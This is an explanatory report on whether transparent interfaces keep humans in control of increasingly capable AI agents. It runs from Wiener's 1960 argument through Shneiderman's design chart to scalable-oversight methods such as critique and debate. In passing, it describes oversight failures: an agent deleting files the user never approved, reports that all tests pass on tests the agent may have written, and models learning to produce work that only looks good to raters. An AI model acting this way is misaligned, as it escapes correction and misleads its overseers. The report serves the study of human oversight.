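# Whether transparent human-computer interfaces can keep humans in the loop as machine capabilities grow

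## What an interface must do to keep a person in the loop

A human-computer interface lets a person learn what a machine is doing and change what it does. Examples include screens, keyboards, warning lights and chat windows. Engineers say a human is "in the loop" when a machine waits for a person's decision before acting. Office computers of the 1990s kept people in the loop without special effort because they did very little until somebody clicked. Keeping people in the loop takes effort with AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out many steps towards a goal. An agent may take hundreds of actions in response to one sentence from its user. Researchers have disagreed since long before AI agents existed about whether a better interface can keep the user's part in the work meaningful as machines grow faster and more capable.

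### The argument of 1960

The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the classic statement of this worry in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960). He granted that people can perhaps eventually understand everything a machine they built does, but they may do so long after it has finished, too late for criticism to prevent anything. Human understanding therefore has to keep pace with the machine's performance. Otherwise, Wiener wrote, "our effective control of our machines may be nullified" by the slowness of human action, just as a car may hit a wall before its driver can react.

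Apart from the problem of speed, an operator may have a working off switch and not know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound but who cannot stand up because they get no signal of their body's position. The same problem can arise when the machine is not fast. In another of Wiener's examples, an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Where people cannot interfere in time, Wiener thought the one remaining safeguard was to be quite sure beforehand that the purpose put into the machine is the purpose they really want. *Toward Ethical AIED* (2022) recounts how the computer scientist Stuart Russell has since used these observations to question the basic assumptions of AI research.

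Wiener's chief example of a machine escaping its maker's control was IBM's checkers program, which learned from past games and after 10 to 20 hours of play could beat its programmer, Arthur Samuel. Samuel replied in *Science* in September 1960 that a machine is not a genie, that it has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

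This is a good answer to anyone who fears that machines have wills. It does little to answer the argument about timing, since the bottle factory has no will either and does exactly what its owner asked. The part about rules is also dated. *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) points out that in systems built by machine learning, the computations come from examples and not from a developer's explicit design. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In draft comments written long after Wiener's death, Samuel (1981) still judged the fears "largely unjustified", while granting that computers had become faster and more complex than Wiener could have foreseen. That was a defensible verdict on the intervening twenty years, but it leaves open what happens when the machines do more.

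A third view appeared in March 1960, two months before Wiener's article. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) hoped for a close partnership in which people set the goals, frame the hypotheses, choose the criteria and evaluate the results, while computers do the routine work in between. Licklider recorded his own working hours and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding data, converting it and plotting graphs. Once he had the graphs, he could see the answer in seconds. Licklider saw the mismatch in speed between people and computers as an economic problem. A computer was too fast and too expensive to wait for one person, so many people should share it.

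Licklider did not expect the partnership between people and computers to last forever. He wrote that symbiosis was "probably not the ultimate paradigm" and that people would supply the goals "at least in the early years". An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would do much militarily significant thinking alone by 1980, which left about five years to build the partnership and 15 to use it, though Licklider added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". Even an interface that serves its users very well can therefore be a temporary solution, and how long it will last is unknown.

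### Two gulfs, and a folder of files

Wiener explained why a person needs timely information but said little about what a machine should display. *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) supplied a vocabulary for that. The vocabulary rests on a cycle, which Michigan Tech's *Norman's Interaction Theory* sets out step by step. A person has a goal, forms an intention, plans a sequence of actions and executes it. The system responds, and the person perceives its new state, interprets it and evaluates it against the goal. The cycle then starts again.

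This can go wrong in two places. The gulf of execution lies between what the person wants and the instructions the machine accepts, and designers narrow it by making commands match the way users think about the task. The gulf of evaluation lies between what the machine displays and what the person needs to know to judge the result. Wiener's ataxia is an unbridged gulf of this second kind. A display narrows the gulf of evaluation when it gives the user a good working picture of the system that is easy to read. Hutchins and colleagues imagine an analyst who sees two clusters of data on a scatter plot, draws a circle around one, and then analyses the circled points separately. Both gulfs are narrow in this example because the plot makes the clusters visible and circling one is the command.

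One ordinary task is tidying a folder of 400 files that have built up over several years, including invoices, photographs, four drafts of one contract and many installers that nobody needs.

In a graphical interface, the user opens the folder and drags the files to where they belong. Nielsen's *Direct manipulation* gives the Macintosh Finder as the canonical example of this kind of interface. Ben Shneiderman, who coined the term "direct manipulation" and defended the idea in a 1997 debate about software agents, defined it by three features: the object of interest stays visible, the user acts on it physically instead of typing commands, and each step is quick, reversible and visible in its effect. The user makes every decision about every file, and the work takes an afternoon. An icon shows a file's name but not its contents, so a user can easily put a badly named contract among the invoices,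 but they chose the place and saw the file go there.

Suppose the user instead pastes the list of file names into a chatbot and asks for a sensible arrangement. Terry and colleagues describe this as a change from invoking operations to specifying an outcome. The chatbot returns six folder names and a list of what goes where. The user no longer chooses the categories or judges which files belong together, but still carries out each move and can refuse any of them. The basis of the sorting is now hard to see. The model had only names to work from, so it may have put a draft among the finished contracts just because the file was called "final". Omissions are even harder to notice, because nothing on the screen would show that 11 of the 400 names were missing from the reply. The user may also come to regard the machine differently. Johnson and Roberts observed in *Direct manipulation* that direct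 manipulation encourages people to think of a system as a tool, while natural language encourages them to think of it as an assistant or coworker.

An agent with command-line access can act on the instruction "tidy this folder" alone. It lists the files, opens some of them, chooses categories, writes and runs a short script, and deletes whatever it has classed as a duplicate. An afternoon's work takes about a minute. The agent also makes decisions the user may not have known were needed, such as which of the four drafts is the real contract, whether two photographs that differ only in resolution are duplicates, and whether tidying includes deleting at all. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, distinguish delegating action, which means having a task performed, from delegating discretion, which means letting someone or something else judge how to perform it. People delegate only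 action to a seatbelt, but they delegate both to an agent.

The result also hides evidence of what the agent did. A deleted file leaves no icon behind, and the folder looks equally neat whether the agent kept the signed contract or an earlier draft. To check the work, the user would have to know what happened between the request and the result. Terry and colleagues therefore add a third gulf to the gulfs of execution and evaluation. They call it the "process gulf", which is the distance a user has to cross to see and steer how the machine does the job. The Finder had no such gulf because users did the job themselves.

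### Transparent in which sense

Designers use "transparent" in two nearly opposite senses. In the first sense, an interface is transparent when its user stops noticing it. Hutchins and colleagues compare the user of a well-made graphical system to a theatre audience that willingly forgets the players are actors. Someone dragging a file feels that the file itself is moving, without thinking about the program that draws it. In the second sense, a system is transparent when it shows how it works. Terry and colleagues define process transparency as the ability to view how an AI is producing an outcome.

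The two senses of transparency hardly conflict in a file manager, because little happens behind the icons that matters to the user, but they do conflict in an agent. An agent that was told to "tidy this folder" and returned a neat folder without asking a single question would be transparent in the sense of going unnoticed, yet its user would know almost nothing about what it had done. Companies often build and market agents to be seamless, but Passi and Singh similarly argue that the more seamless a system is, the harder its failures are to notice. They want deliberate points of friction where a user can inspect, contest, redirect or halt the work.

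From here on, this report uses "transparent" only in the sense of revealing. A transparent interface shows what a system is doing, why, and what the user can change, in a form that the particular user can understand. The form matters because a complete log of the agent's commands reveals everything about the folder to a programmer but very little to an accountant.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of it

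A person is in the loop when the machine waits for their decision before acting, and on the loop when the machine acts by itself while they watch and can intervene. A person who learns of the action only afterwards, or never, is out of the loop. For example, an agent that asks for approval before every deletion (a permission prompt) keeps its user in the loop. If it deletes files while showing a live log and a stop button, the user is on the loop. If it only reports afterwards that the folder is tidy, the user is out of the loop.

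Wiener's argument about speed applies differently to these arrangements. When a person is on the loop, the machine's speed limits how long they have to notice a mistake, and a script can empty a folder before anyone has read the first line of the log. When a person is in the loop, the machine waits for their answer, so the difference in speed causes delay rather than danger. Answering 400 questions at ten seconds each takes more than an hour, so anyone in a hurry will want the agent to ask less often.

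Making a system wait for a person's input does not guarantee that the person thinks, either. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an essay on lessons from aviation, uses "in the loop" more loosely, to describe people who take an active part in the work rather than only monitoring it. It warns that people who have been largely out of the loop return to a task with reduced situation awareness, meaning a weaker grasp of what the system is doing and will do next. A user who clicks "approve" 400 times without reading is in the loop under the formal definition but not under this looser one.

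### Four conditions

Passi and Singh, who studied agents in a computational biology laboratory, argue that effective oversight (monitoring a machine's work with the power to correct or stop it) requires adequate knowledge, sufficient observation, meaningful control and timely intervention. These requirements are a better test of whether a person's part is meaningful than that person's place in the workflow.

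Knowledge means having a realistic idea of what the system can do and how it tends to fail. The owner of the folder should know, for instance, that the agent may judge a file by its name. Observation means seeing and understanding the intermediate steps and assumptions as well as the final output. Control means being able to direct the work, for example by confining the agent to one folder, forbidding deletion or requiring confirmation for certain actions. Intervention means pausing, redirecting, undoing or shutting down before errors compound. It depends heavily on the other conditions, because a pause button is no use to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it, as in Wiener's example of ataxia. In the systems that Passi and Singh observed, builders mostly provided for intervention, and sometimes for control, but neglected knowledge and observation, partly because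 a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what an agent has been doing.

These conditions are hard to use as a test because "adequate", "sufficient", "meaningful" and "timely" come without thresholds, and the same screen may satisfy all of them for one user and none for another. Passi and Singh acknowledge this by asking builders to fit what they show to the domain, the task and the person, and to put less emphasis on an exhaustive record than on cues that reveal a failure while there is still time to act. They also hold that an interface alone is not enough, since employers decide whether the person has the time, training and authority to step in. Still, the conditions make "meaningful" participation specific enough to assess in a particular case. Participation is meaningful to the extent that the person knew where the system was likely to fail, could see and understand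 the step that mattered, and had the power and time to change it.

People disagree about whether users can keep meeting these conditions as machines improve. One view is that good design can increase human control and automation together, so that even a highly automated system leaves its user in charge. Another is that people should leave the individual steps to machines, decide on goals and standards instead, and use machines to help them check the results. A third is that people will be unable to keep up with whatever the interface shows them, because machines will become too fast and capable for anyone to follow.

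## The case that good design raises human control along with automation

People who believe that design can raise human control and automation together usually start from the work of Ben Shneiderman, the advocate of direct manipulation. At two user interface conferences in early 1997, he debated Pattie Maes, who ran the Software Agents Group at the MIT Media Laboratory. Maes wanted software that takes the initiative for its users, while Shneiderman wanted users to see what mattered and act on it themselves.

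### The debates of 1997

Shneiderman and Maes (1997), in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, published excerpts from both debates. Shneiderman argued largely by demonstration. His FilmFinder plotted about 1,500 films as dots by year and popularity. Moving a slider removed the long films or the old ones within a tenth of a second, and titles appeared once fewer than 25 dots remained. A similar display plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and days spent waiting for a decision on their treatment. The rules allowed 25 days, but many had waited far longer. Some dots also formed odd stripes, which Shneiderman's team took for a bug until they clicked on them and found groups of young people arrested in one county on one day for possessing narcotics. He argued that nobody could have programmed an agent to look for that pattern because nobody expected it.

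He cared most about responsibility. Users who understand the display and can predict what their actions will do can take responsibility for the results. In his view, describing agents as intelligent and autonomous made the computer sound responsible for failures that were always caused by a programmer or an operator.

Maes used "agent" in a fairly modest sense, for software that knows one person's habits, takes initiative, keeps running while the person does other things, and adapts as their interests change. Her group's Kasbah system let a user tell an agent to sell a second-hand CD, starting at $12, going no lower than $9, and holding out until near the end of two months. She argued that people would need such help partly because the web had changed what they dealt with. Twenty years earlier, every file on a computer was where its user had put it, but the web changed constantly and had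 no structure that anyone could draw. Most new users also had no training, and they had more and more to keep track of, which leads people to delegate. She said a better interface would not remove the need, since she wouldn't fix her own car even if the engine had a perfect interface for it.

Maes and Shneiderman's views were closer than the debate's billing suggested. In a written statement for the second debate, published as *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997), Maes predicted that direct manipulation "will have to give way to some form of delegation", but on stage she called the approaches complementary. An agent operates an application much as a person does, she argued, so the person still needs a good interface when they want to bypass the agent. She named understanding and control as the main problems in designing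 agents, and Shneiderman said he might have written that slide himself. He conceded "half a point" by welcoming adaptive algorithms "below the table", much as a car's engine adjusts itself to the temperature while the driver just turns the key. His condition was that the behaviour the user sees stays predictable.

That compromise works when nothing below the table needs the user's judgement. Software can decide where to store a file on a disk, but the user should judge which of four drafts of a contract to delete. A member of the audience asked the speakers about medical systems and cockpits, where mistakes matter more. Maes replied that she had chosen problems in which errors do little harm, such as suggesting the wrong web page, because she thought it would be very hard to make agents that always do the right thing. Shneiderman warned that operators who cannot predict an automatic system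 will switch it off in an emergency, even if it would have helped them. Neither answer covers an agent that does consequential work and is usually right.

### Two axes instead of one

Both speakers had talked as if handing work to a machine meant giving up some control. Shneiderman later attacked that assumption, which he traced to a scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. The scale runs from level 1, where the computer offers no help, to level 10, where it decides everything and ignores the human. At level 5 the computer acts if a person approves, which puts the person in the loop. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action, and at level 7 the computer acts first and informs the person afterwards. Each step up the scale leaves the human with less control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, admits that his own textbook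 repeated this one-dimensional picture.

Shneiderman instead proposes a chart with automation on the horizontal axis and human control on the vertical one, so a designer can consider each separately. He illustrates this with four designs for a device that gives patients pain relief.

| Human control | Automation | Other examples | Pain relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines | A drip delivers a fixed amount of morphine |
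| Low | High | Airbags, pacemakers | A machine sets the dose from the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors |
| High | Low | Bicycles, pianos | The patient squeezes a trigger, and a lock prevents doses too close together |
| High | High | Elevators, digital cameras | The patient squeezes a trigger, software adjusts the dose to the patient and the disease, and hospital staff monitor the pumps |

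The last design works because it divides the job according to who knows what. Patients can tell how much they hurt, which sensors cannot measure, so they have real control over that part of the problem. Software and hospital staff manage the risk of a dangerous dose, because patients cannot tell how close the next dose comes to one.

Shneiderman thinks some systems should favor either automation or human control rather than combine high levels of both. An airbag must deploy too quickly for a person to make the decision, and people who play the piano mostly want to play it themselves. He also marks danger zones at the edges of his chart of automation and human control. Boeing's 737 MAX had too much automation. Its flight software depended on a single sensor, the manual did not mention the software, and pilots had no training in overriding it. Too much human control can also be deadly, so aircraft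 block reverse thrust until a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) treats these as separate risks, called over-automation and over-control.

*Human-controllable AI* (2025) puts high-speed trading algorithms without trader oversight in the high-autonomy, low-control corner of its chart, because they could destabilise a market before anyone reacts. This is Wiener's problem of speed, and a better display would not solve it, since traders still could not react in milliseconds. The paper proposes confining such systems within boundaries that people define, while Shneiderman observes that market managers with adequate logs can often repair the damage later. Both measures are sensible, but people carry them out before or after the trading, so no one controls it while it happens.

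The chart also has no units. Shneiderman calls for objective measures of control and autonomy, but until these exist, it is easy to place any product that people like in the top right corner. His list of open problems includes the loss of skills that people need when automation fails and the difficulty of staying vigilant with little to do. He also uses "control" differently from Sheridan and Verplank. Their scale records who decides on each action, whereas he often means whether people get the result they want. A person can lose the first kind of control and gain the second, like Maes's car owner, who has no say in how the mechanic works but ends up with a car that runs.

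### A camera and a coding agent

The digital camera is probably Shneiderman's best example. A phone shows a preview of the picture, which changes smoothly as the user moves or zooms. The software sets the focus and aperture and compensates for shaking hands and difficult light. The user can turn off the flash, choose a portrait mode or a panorama, and crop or brighten the photograph afterwards. If the camera focuses on a bush and blurs the person behind it, the user can tap the person on the screen to refocus. Few people who take photographs this way could set an aperture by hand, and they get more of the pictures they want because the software does it for them.

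An older camera did worse at the second debate of 1997. Maes had suggested that autofocus cameras were a kind of agent, and Alan Wexelblat used Shneiderman's to take pictures while the two spoke. The camera focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame, but Wexelblat did not know this and pointed it at the stage in general. It focused on a poster in the background, and almost all the photographs were unusable. Shneiderman blamed himself for not explaining the camera, Wexelblat as its user, and the manufacturer for not providing proper feedback. Wexelblat could surely have recognised a blurred photograph if the camera had shown him one in time to take another.

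A present-day coding agent belongs far to the right on the same chart. Given a sentence or two of instructions, it can read a project, change dozens of files, run the program, notice an error and try again. Its height on the chart depends on how the programmer uses it. If the agent works on a separate copy of the project, and the programmer reads a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code and can restore the earlier version with one command, it probably belongs in the top right corner. If the programmer instead lets the agent change a live service and reads only its closing summary, it belongs at the bottom right.

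If a shop owner who cannot read code uses the careful arrangement, the owner still has the comparison and the undo command but doesn't know which change to undo. An agent's position on the chart therefore depends on who is using it and for what task.

Shneiderman's design principles raise the same difficulty. They include the visible objects and quick, reversible actions of direct manipulation, along with progress indicators and completion reports. A coding agent's screen can offer nearly all of these, but a completion report means less from an agent than from an elevator. After an elevator's tone sounds, the doors open and passengers can see whether they have reached their floor. A user told by an agent that all tests pass may have to ask what the tests covered and whether the agent wrote them.

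### Interfaces as part of the alignment problem

In AI research, "alignment" means getting a system to do what people intend without harmful side effects. Researchers have mostly tried to achieve it by changing how they train models. Terry and colleagues argue that users also need ways to align a system while using it. They divide this work into three parts, which they illustrate with the request "Write a TODO app".

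Specification alignment means agreeing on what to make. The user has not specified a programming language or any features, so the assistant might first reply that it will write a JavaScript app in which users can add and delete items. Process alignment means agreeing on how to make it, for instance which code libraries to use. Evaluation alignment means helping the user check whether the app does what they wanted and, if possible, understand how it works. Terry and colleagues think it is often quicker to let the system produce something and then correct it than to agree first, unless its actions are costly, unsafe or impossible to undo.

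One example is a spreadsheet tool by Michael Xieyang Liu and colleagues for people who do not program. A user describes a calculation in ordinary words and a language model writes the code. The tool then translates the code into plain-language steps, which the user can edit and send back to produce new code. Participants in Liu's study found the steps useful for understanding and debugging. A fixed procedure does the translation, so the steps come from the code itself. If a language model summarised its own code instead, it could describe steps that the code does not contain.

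Mathematicians can do very little without modern notation, and Linus Lee, who designs experimental software for reading and writing, thinks people will be equally helpless with superhuman intelligence unless they have the right interfaces to it. On this view, interface design is itself an alignment problem, because interfaces supply the vocabulary that people and machines use to keep their purposes matched. Lee does not think chat supplies that vocabulary, and asks what it would mean to select a thought by dragging across it or to zoom in on a question. These questions are suggestive, but there is no tested design behind them yet. The comparison with notation also sets a high standard, because algebra helps people check a calculation as well as express it, and an interface to a superhuman machine would have to do both.

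Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen built something closer to a working example in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017). Their tool helps people design fonts. An image of one letter at 64 by 64 pixels contains 4,096 numbers, but a neural network trained on more than 50,000 fonts can produce a recognisable letter from only 40. To teach the tool what "bold" means, a user picks some bold fonts and some ordinary ones. The tool averages the 40 numbers over each group and subtracts one average from the other:

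*b* = average(bold fonts) − average(ordinary fonts)

If *z* is the 40 numbers describing a new font, the tool makes the font bolder by moving from *z* to *z* + *ab*, where *a* sets the amount of boldness. (The model adjusts the sum slightly to keep the vector's length constant.) In a capital A, the tool moves the crossbar down and thickens the inner strokes more slowly, as professional designers do to keep the letter legible, because thickening every line equally would soon fill the hole. The network learned this rule from the fonts without anyone programming it, and the interface lets an amateur use it.

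Carter and Nielsen want interfaces to give people new operations to think with, rather than treat the computer as an oracle that takes a problem away and returns an answer. Photoshop, for example, lets its users think of applying the clone stamp to a layer. Similarly, a person who plays with the font tool may come to think of boldness or serifs as directions in which any font can move.

Carter and Nielsen also want to strengthen the user, but they disagree with Shneiderman about what makes an interface good. Shneiderman wants interfaces to be comprehensible and predictable. Carter and Nielsen argue that an interface everybody finds easy at once is often a cliché that reveals nothing new about its subject. They recall that Richard Feynman's diagrams baffled physicists in 1948 but later proved more powerful than the familiar algebra. This is a fair point about experts who have years to learn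 a notation, but it is less helpful to someone who has to decide within hours whether to approve an agent's work.

A good interface, such as the font tool, can still leave a model's biases hidden. With some face-generating models, using the same method to add a "smile" also made faces look more feminine, because more of the women than the men in the training pictures were smiling. A user adjusting one portrait might see the change without knowing its cause. Carter and Nielsen say that people can often correct such a bias once they know of it, but that nobody yet knows how to make sure an audit finds every bias. They also accept that machines may eventually exceed people on most or all cognitive tasks, but argue that learning new ways to think would still be worthwhile, as learning chess is. This is a good reason to build such tools, but getting better at chess gives a player no control over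 a stronger machine.

### Steering at every turn

*Cyborgism*, a 2023 post on an online forum for AI safety research by researchers writing as NicholasKees and janus, took the most radical version of this position. It proposed using language models to speed up alignment research without building autonomous research assistants. The researchers feared that making models into good assistants meant giving them what dangerous agents still lacked, such as lasting goals and the ability to stay on task, so they wanted a person to provide these instead.

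The plan relied on base models, which are language models trained only to continue text and not yet trained to behave as assistants. A base model can continue a story, a proof or an argument between philosophers, but it tends to wander because the text has no overall aim. A person who intervenes often enough can provide one. NicholasKees and janus wrote that the human would then be in control "because the human is the only one steering".

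Their main example of a tool is Loom. The user writes an opening and the model returns several possible continuations. The user chooses one, edits it if they like, and either asks for more continuations from that point or goes back to an earlier fork to try another branch, building a tree of texts. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) had described the thinking behind such an interface in *Multiversal views on language models*, which calls language models "multiverse generators", and had tested one with GPT-3. In an appendix to *Cyborgism*, janus recalls being able to take the text anywhere without writing a word, using a forerunner of Loom that showed up to a dozen continuations at once.

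*Pantheon Interface* presents a later tool from the same project in which the AI prompts the user, reversing the usual roles. The user types out their thoughts one at a time, and AI characters called daemons read them and respond when ready with comments and questions meant to encourage further thought. Because the user loses little by ignoring a bad question, Pantheon requires much less judgement from the user than an agent that returns finished work, but it also does much less of the work.

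Commenters on the cyborgism post argued about whether the person really does the steering. One objected that nobody knows how to tell whether a person still controls a cyborg they have become part of. Another, who liked the project, thought the claim about steering held an important truth but was false as an unconditional statement, because the model also sets a direction within every passage it writes. The limited information in the person's choices supports this point. Choosing one of eight continuations conveys at most three bits, as much as three yes-or-no answers, so twenty such choices convey at most 60 bits, and the model settles everything else in those passages. Small inputs can still matter a great deal, but a person who wants a continuation the model hasn't offered has to think of it and write it themselves.

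A third commenter described no longer feeling any barrier between their own thoughts and the generated text. janus replied that this feeling was familiar, and that they had designed interfaces to encourage it because a good interface should be invisible. An interface that is "transparent" in this sense goes unnoticed, which fits poorly with a promise that the person stays in charge. But janus also said that seeing many continuations side by side helps to interrupt the feeling, because it shows how arbitrary each one is.

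The post acknowledges that much of its evidence was anecdotal, and janus said GPT-3 had not been a massive direct help with alignment research. The post also warned that people would be tempted to use records of a person's steering to automate the steering, and some commenters expected fully automated systems to outcompete partly human ones anyway. The claim about steering has since become harder to apply. NicholasKees and janus argued that further training gives a model preferences of its own, which influence the text in ways users cannot see. The chat assistants and coding agents that most people now use have all had such training. Loom's method of frequent choice among alternatives can still give their users more control over the text, but the models' own preferences now steer it too.

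### When can a person judge the result?

All these designs let people choose, correct or reject what a machine produces. This gives them high control only if they can tell good output from bad. Camera users can, because almost anyone can judge a holiday photograph and the standard is mostly the photographer's own taste.

Users can also judge some of the work of far more advanced systems. An illustration, a melody, the layout of a poster or the tone of a letter to a friend is largely good if the person who asked for it thinks so. Better models do not weaken the user's judgement here, so control and automation can most plausibly keep rising together on these tasks. The main difficulty is the amount of output. Terry and colleagues report that users of music generators and similar systems sometimes feel overwhelmed by how much the systems produce.

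People can also keep control where checking a result is much easier than producing it. A person who could not work out a timetable for a school of 900 pupils can confirm, perhaps with the help of a simple program, that no teacher is in two rooms at once. But such checks cover only the requirements somebody thought to write down, and a timetable can meet all of them and still give one teacher every late class on Friday.

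Code partly meets the condition. The shop owner can open a new booking page, make a booking and see whether it appears in the calendar. But the page may still store customers' passwords insecurely or fail when two people book at the same moment, and the owner will not see either problem. Terry and colleagues point out that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program is correct. Experts can still verify particular programs, though this can take a great deal of work. Mathematical proofs can be as hard to check. Twelve referees spent four years on a computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and concluded that they could not certify it. A later computer-checked proof settled the matter.

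In other cases a good result looks wrong at first. When the Go program AlphaGo played its famous move 37, experts were surprised, and only detailed analysis persuaded them that the move was excellent. An expert given ten seconds to veto it might well have blocked the best move of the game. Business strategies and long medical treatments are even harder to judge, because their results may take months or years to show, as they did for the owner of Wiener's bottle factory.

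Good design can help users judge some results that they otherwise couldn't. For code, Terry and colleagues suggest comments, explanations in ordinary language, diagrams, and running the program in a sealed test environment where the user can watch what it does. For an image meant to blend two painting styles, they suggest also showing each style separately for comparison. When users can't judge a change in advance, making it reversible lets them try it and go back, provided they notice any fault before the harm is done. Undoing a change that leaked a password, for example, doesn't make the password secret again.

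Terry and colleagues do not think such measures will always be enough. Designers could in principle bridge the gulfs of execution and evaluation in ordinary software, but with sufficiently advanced AI these gulfs may be impossible to bridge completely, and for many combinations of user and task the user may never be able to fully verify or understand the output. This is a large concession from researchers who favour better interfaces. The shop owner's case shows that the problem can arise without superhuman machines. A better interface will not give the owner a programmer's judgement about password storage, though another programmer, or perhaps another machine, could supply it.

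## The case for moving people to higher-level decisions, with machines helping them check

The shop owner who cannot read code can still decide what a booking page should do, what it must never do, and how much to spend on it. Some researchers think people should keep making decisions like these and choosing between plans, but should stop approving individual steps and instead check samples of the work with help from other machines. The owner might have a second model search the code for security faults, then review its findings and decide whether to release the page.

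### Managing agents at Anthropic

Employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already work much like this. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August the agents that employees ran themselves worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. In research the ratio was 19 to one, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week, at 250 words a minute. It would take 12 hours in marketing and communications, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, as Hochstein (2026) notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*. A week has only 168 hours, so an engineer could not read it all, however well a screen presented it.

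Employees therefore do more of what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work". They write standing instructions for agents, build dashboards to watch them, plan work for several agents at once and set one agent to review another. The share of employees' interactive Claude sessions that consisted of such work rose from 10 to 22 percent, and reached 29 percent among infrastructure staff. The overall rise happened within six months, according to Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*. These figures come from an automatic classifier that sorted 2,000 one-line chat summaries, so they measure what the sessions were about and may not match how people divided their working day.

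This work has an interface problem of its own. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), titled after one employee's description of the job, reports that agents spent 80 percent of session time waiting for a person. (Neely points out that such a measure also counts time when the person has gone home for the night.) An engineer complained that one agent asks for help opening a juice box as urgently as another asks for help with a bleeding finger. According to Hochstein, this happens because the agents don't have a good picture of what the engineer is doing, so they cannot tell when an interruption is worthwhile. People who give up the individual steps still need an interface that shows them the most urgent requests first.

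It is harder to tell whether the work suffers. Wilmers and colleagues compared code that agents wrote with code that the same employees wrote by hand in the same month and part of the project. Employees later deleted or reversed both kinds at similar rates. This is encouraging, but the comparison misses any mistakes that employees didn't notice.

### One long report and three ways to check it

"Scalable oversight" means using AI to help people judge work they could not judge on their own. Researchers at Google DeepMind prefer "amplified oversight", because "scalable" can also mean reviewing more items.

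Suppose a town council asks an AI system whether to repair or replace an old bridge, and the system produces a 150-page report recommending replacement. The official who has to advise the council has one afternoon to review it and no training in engineering.

The simplest method is critique. A second model reads the report and its sources and lists possible errors, with a page number and a reason for each. The list might include a scaffolding cost counted twice on page 83. The official would probably never have found this error alone, but can confirm it in two minutes by adding up the column on that page. They then send the report back or ask whether the recommendation still holds after the correction.

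Having one model critique another's work might succeed because the critic only has to find an error, while the author has to avoid them all. Researchers hope that finding errors will therefore stay easier than avoiding them, even when the author is the more capable model. But the critic may miss errors, so an empty list is only weak evidence that the work is correct. A long list can also mislead people if the one error that reverses the recommendation is buried among 40 misprints.

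In a debate, one model argues for replacing the bridge and another for repairing it. They answer each other over several rounds, and the official reads the exchange and decides which is right. The first model may argue that the steel has lost a third of its thickness. The second might reply that this measurement comes from a single corroded joint, and cite the page of the inspection record that lists the others. The official can settle that point by opening the record. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose, since the opposing model can win by pointing to its weakest part. But if the dispute depends on something the official cannot check, such as how fast a particular alloy weakens under repeated stress, the more persuasive model may win even if it is wrong.

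Decomposition splits a question into smaller ones. Whether replacement is cheaper over 50 years depends on how long the present bridge will last, what repairs cost, what a new bridge costs, and what closing the road costs the town. The official can split each of these again until the parts are small enough for a person to check, perhaps with help from a model that works on that part alone. Somebody also has to check that the answers are consistent. The repair estimate might be based on closing the bridge for a summer, and the traffic estimate on keeping it open. Each estimate could be correct given its own assumption, but the conclusion drawn from them could still be wrong.

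The official's verdict may affect more than one bridge, because AI companies train models on human judgements of their output. If people approve work that only looks good, the next model learns to produce more of it.

### What happened when people had help

Researchers at Google DeepMind argue that people and machines make different mistakes, so they can check work better together than either could alone. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this on the task of judging whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model, was accurate. Their AI checker broke a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that gave it as the checker's confidence.

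The checker judged 87.7 percent of the sentences correctly. Paid raters, whom the team had not selected for skill at fact-checking, were right 75.1 percent of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62 percent or lower, a majority vote of the raters was right 71.3 percent of the time, compared with 60.5 percent for the checker. When the team used the raters' votes for those sentences and the checker's verdicts for the rest, accuracy on the whole set rose to 89.3 percent.

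Jain and colleagues then gave different groups of raters different parts of the checker's output. On the 280 hard sentences, raters who saw only its search results and quotations were right 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 69.3 percent for raters with no help. Raters who also saw its reasoning and verdicts did very well when the checker was right, with one group reaching 86 percent accuracy, but did worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's wider safety strategy, describes the same danger of overreliance, in which a rater given a persuasive explanation defers to the machine. Showing people more of a machine's reasoning can therefore make them worse judges of its work, even if all of that reasoning is relevant.

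One group read a form of debate, with one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. These raters did not over-rely on the machine, but they were no more accurate than raters with no help, and they may have ignored the arguments. This was a weak test of debate because neither side replied to the other, the team had not trained the model to argue both sides, and raters had to read twice as much text as in the next longest version.

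Other results with human judges are mixed. Jain and colleagues write that CriticGPT, a model OpenAI built to find errors in other models' work, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. Debate has helped human judges only where the debaters knew something the judge did not. This applies to the official with the bridge report, since the debaters have read all 150 pages.

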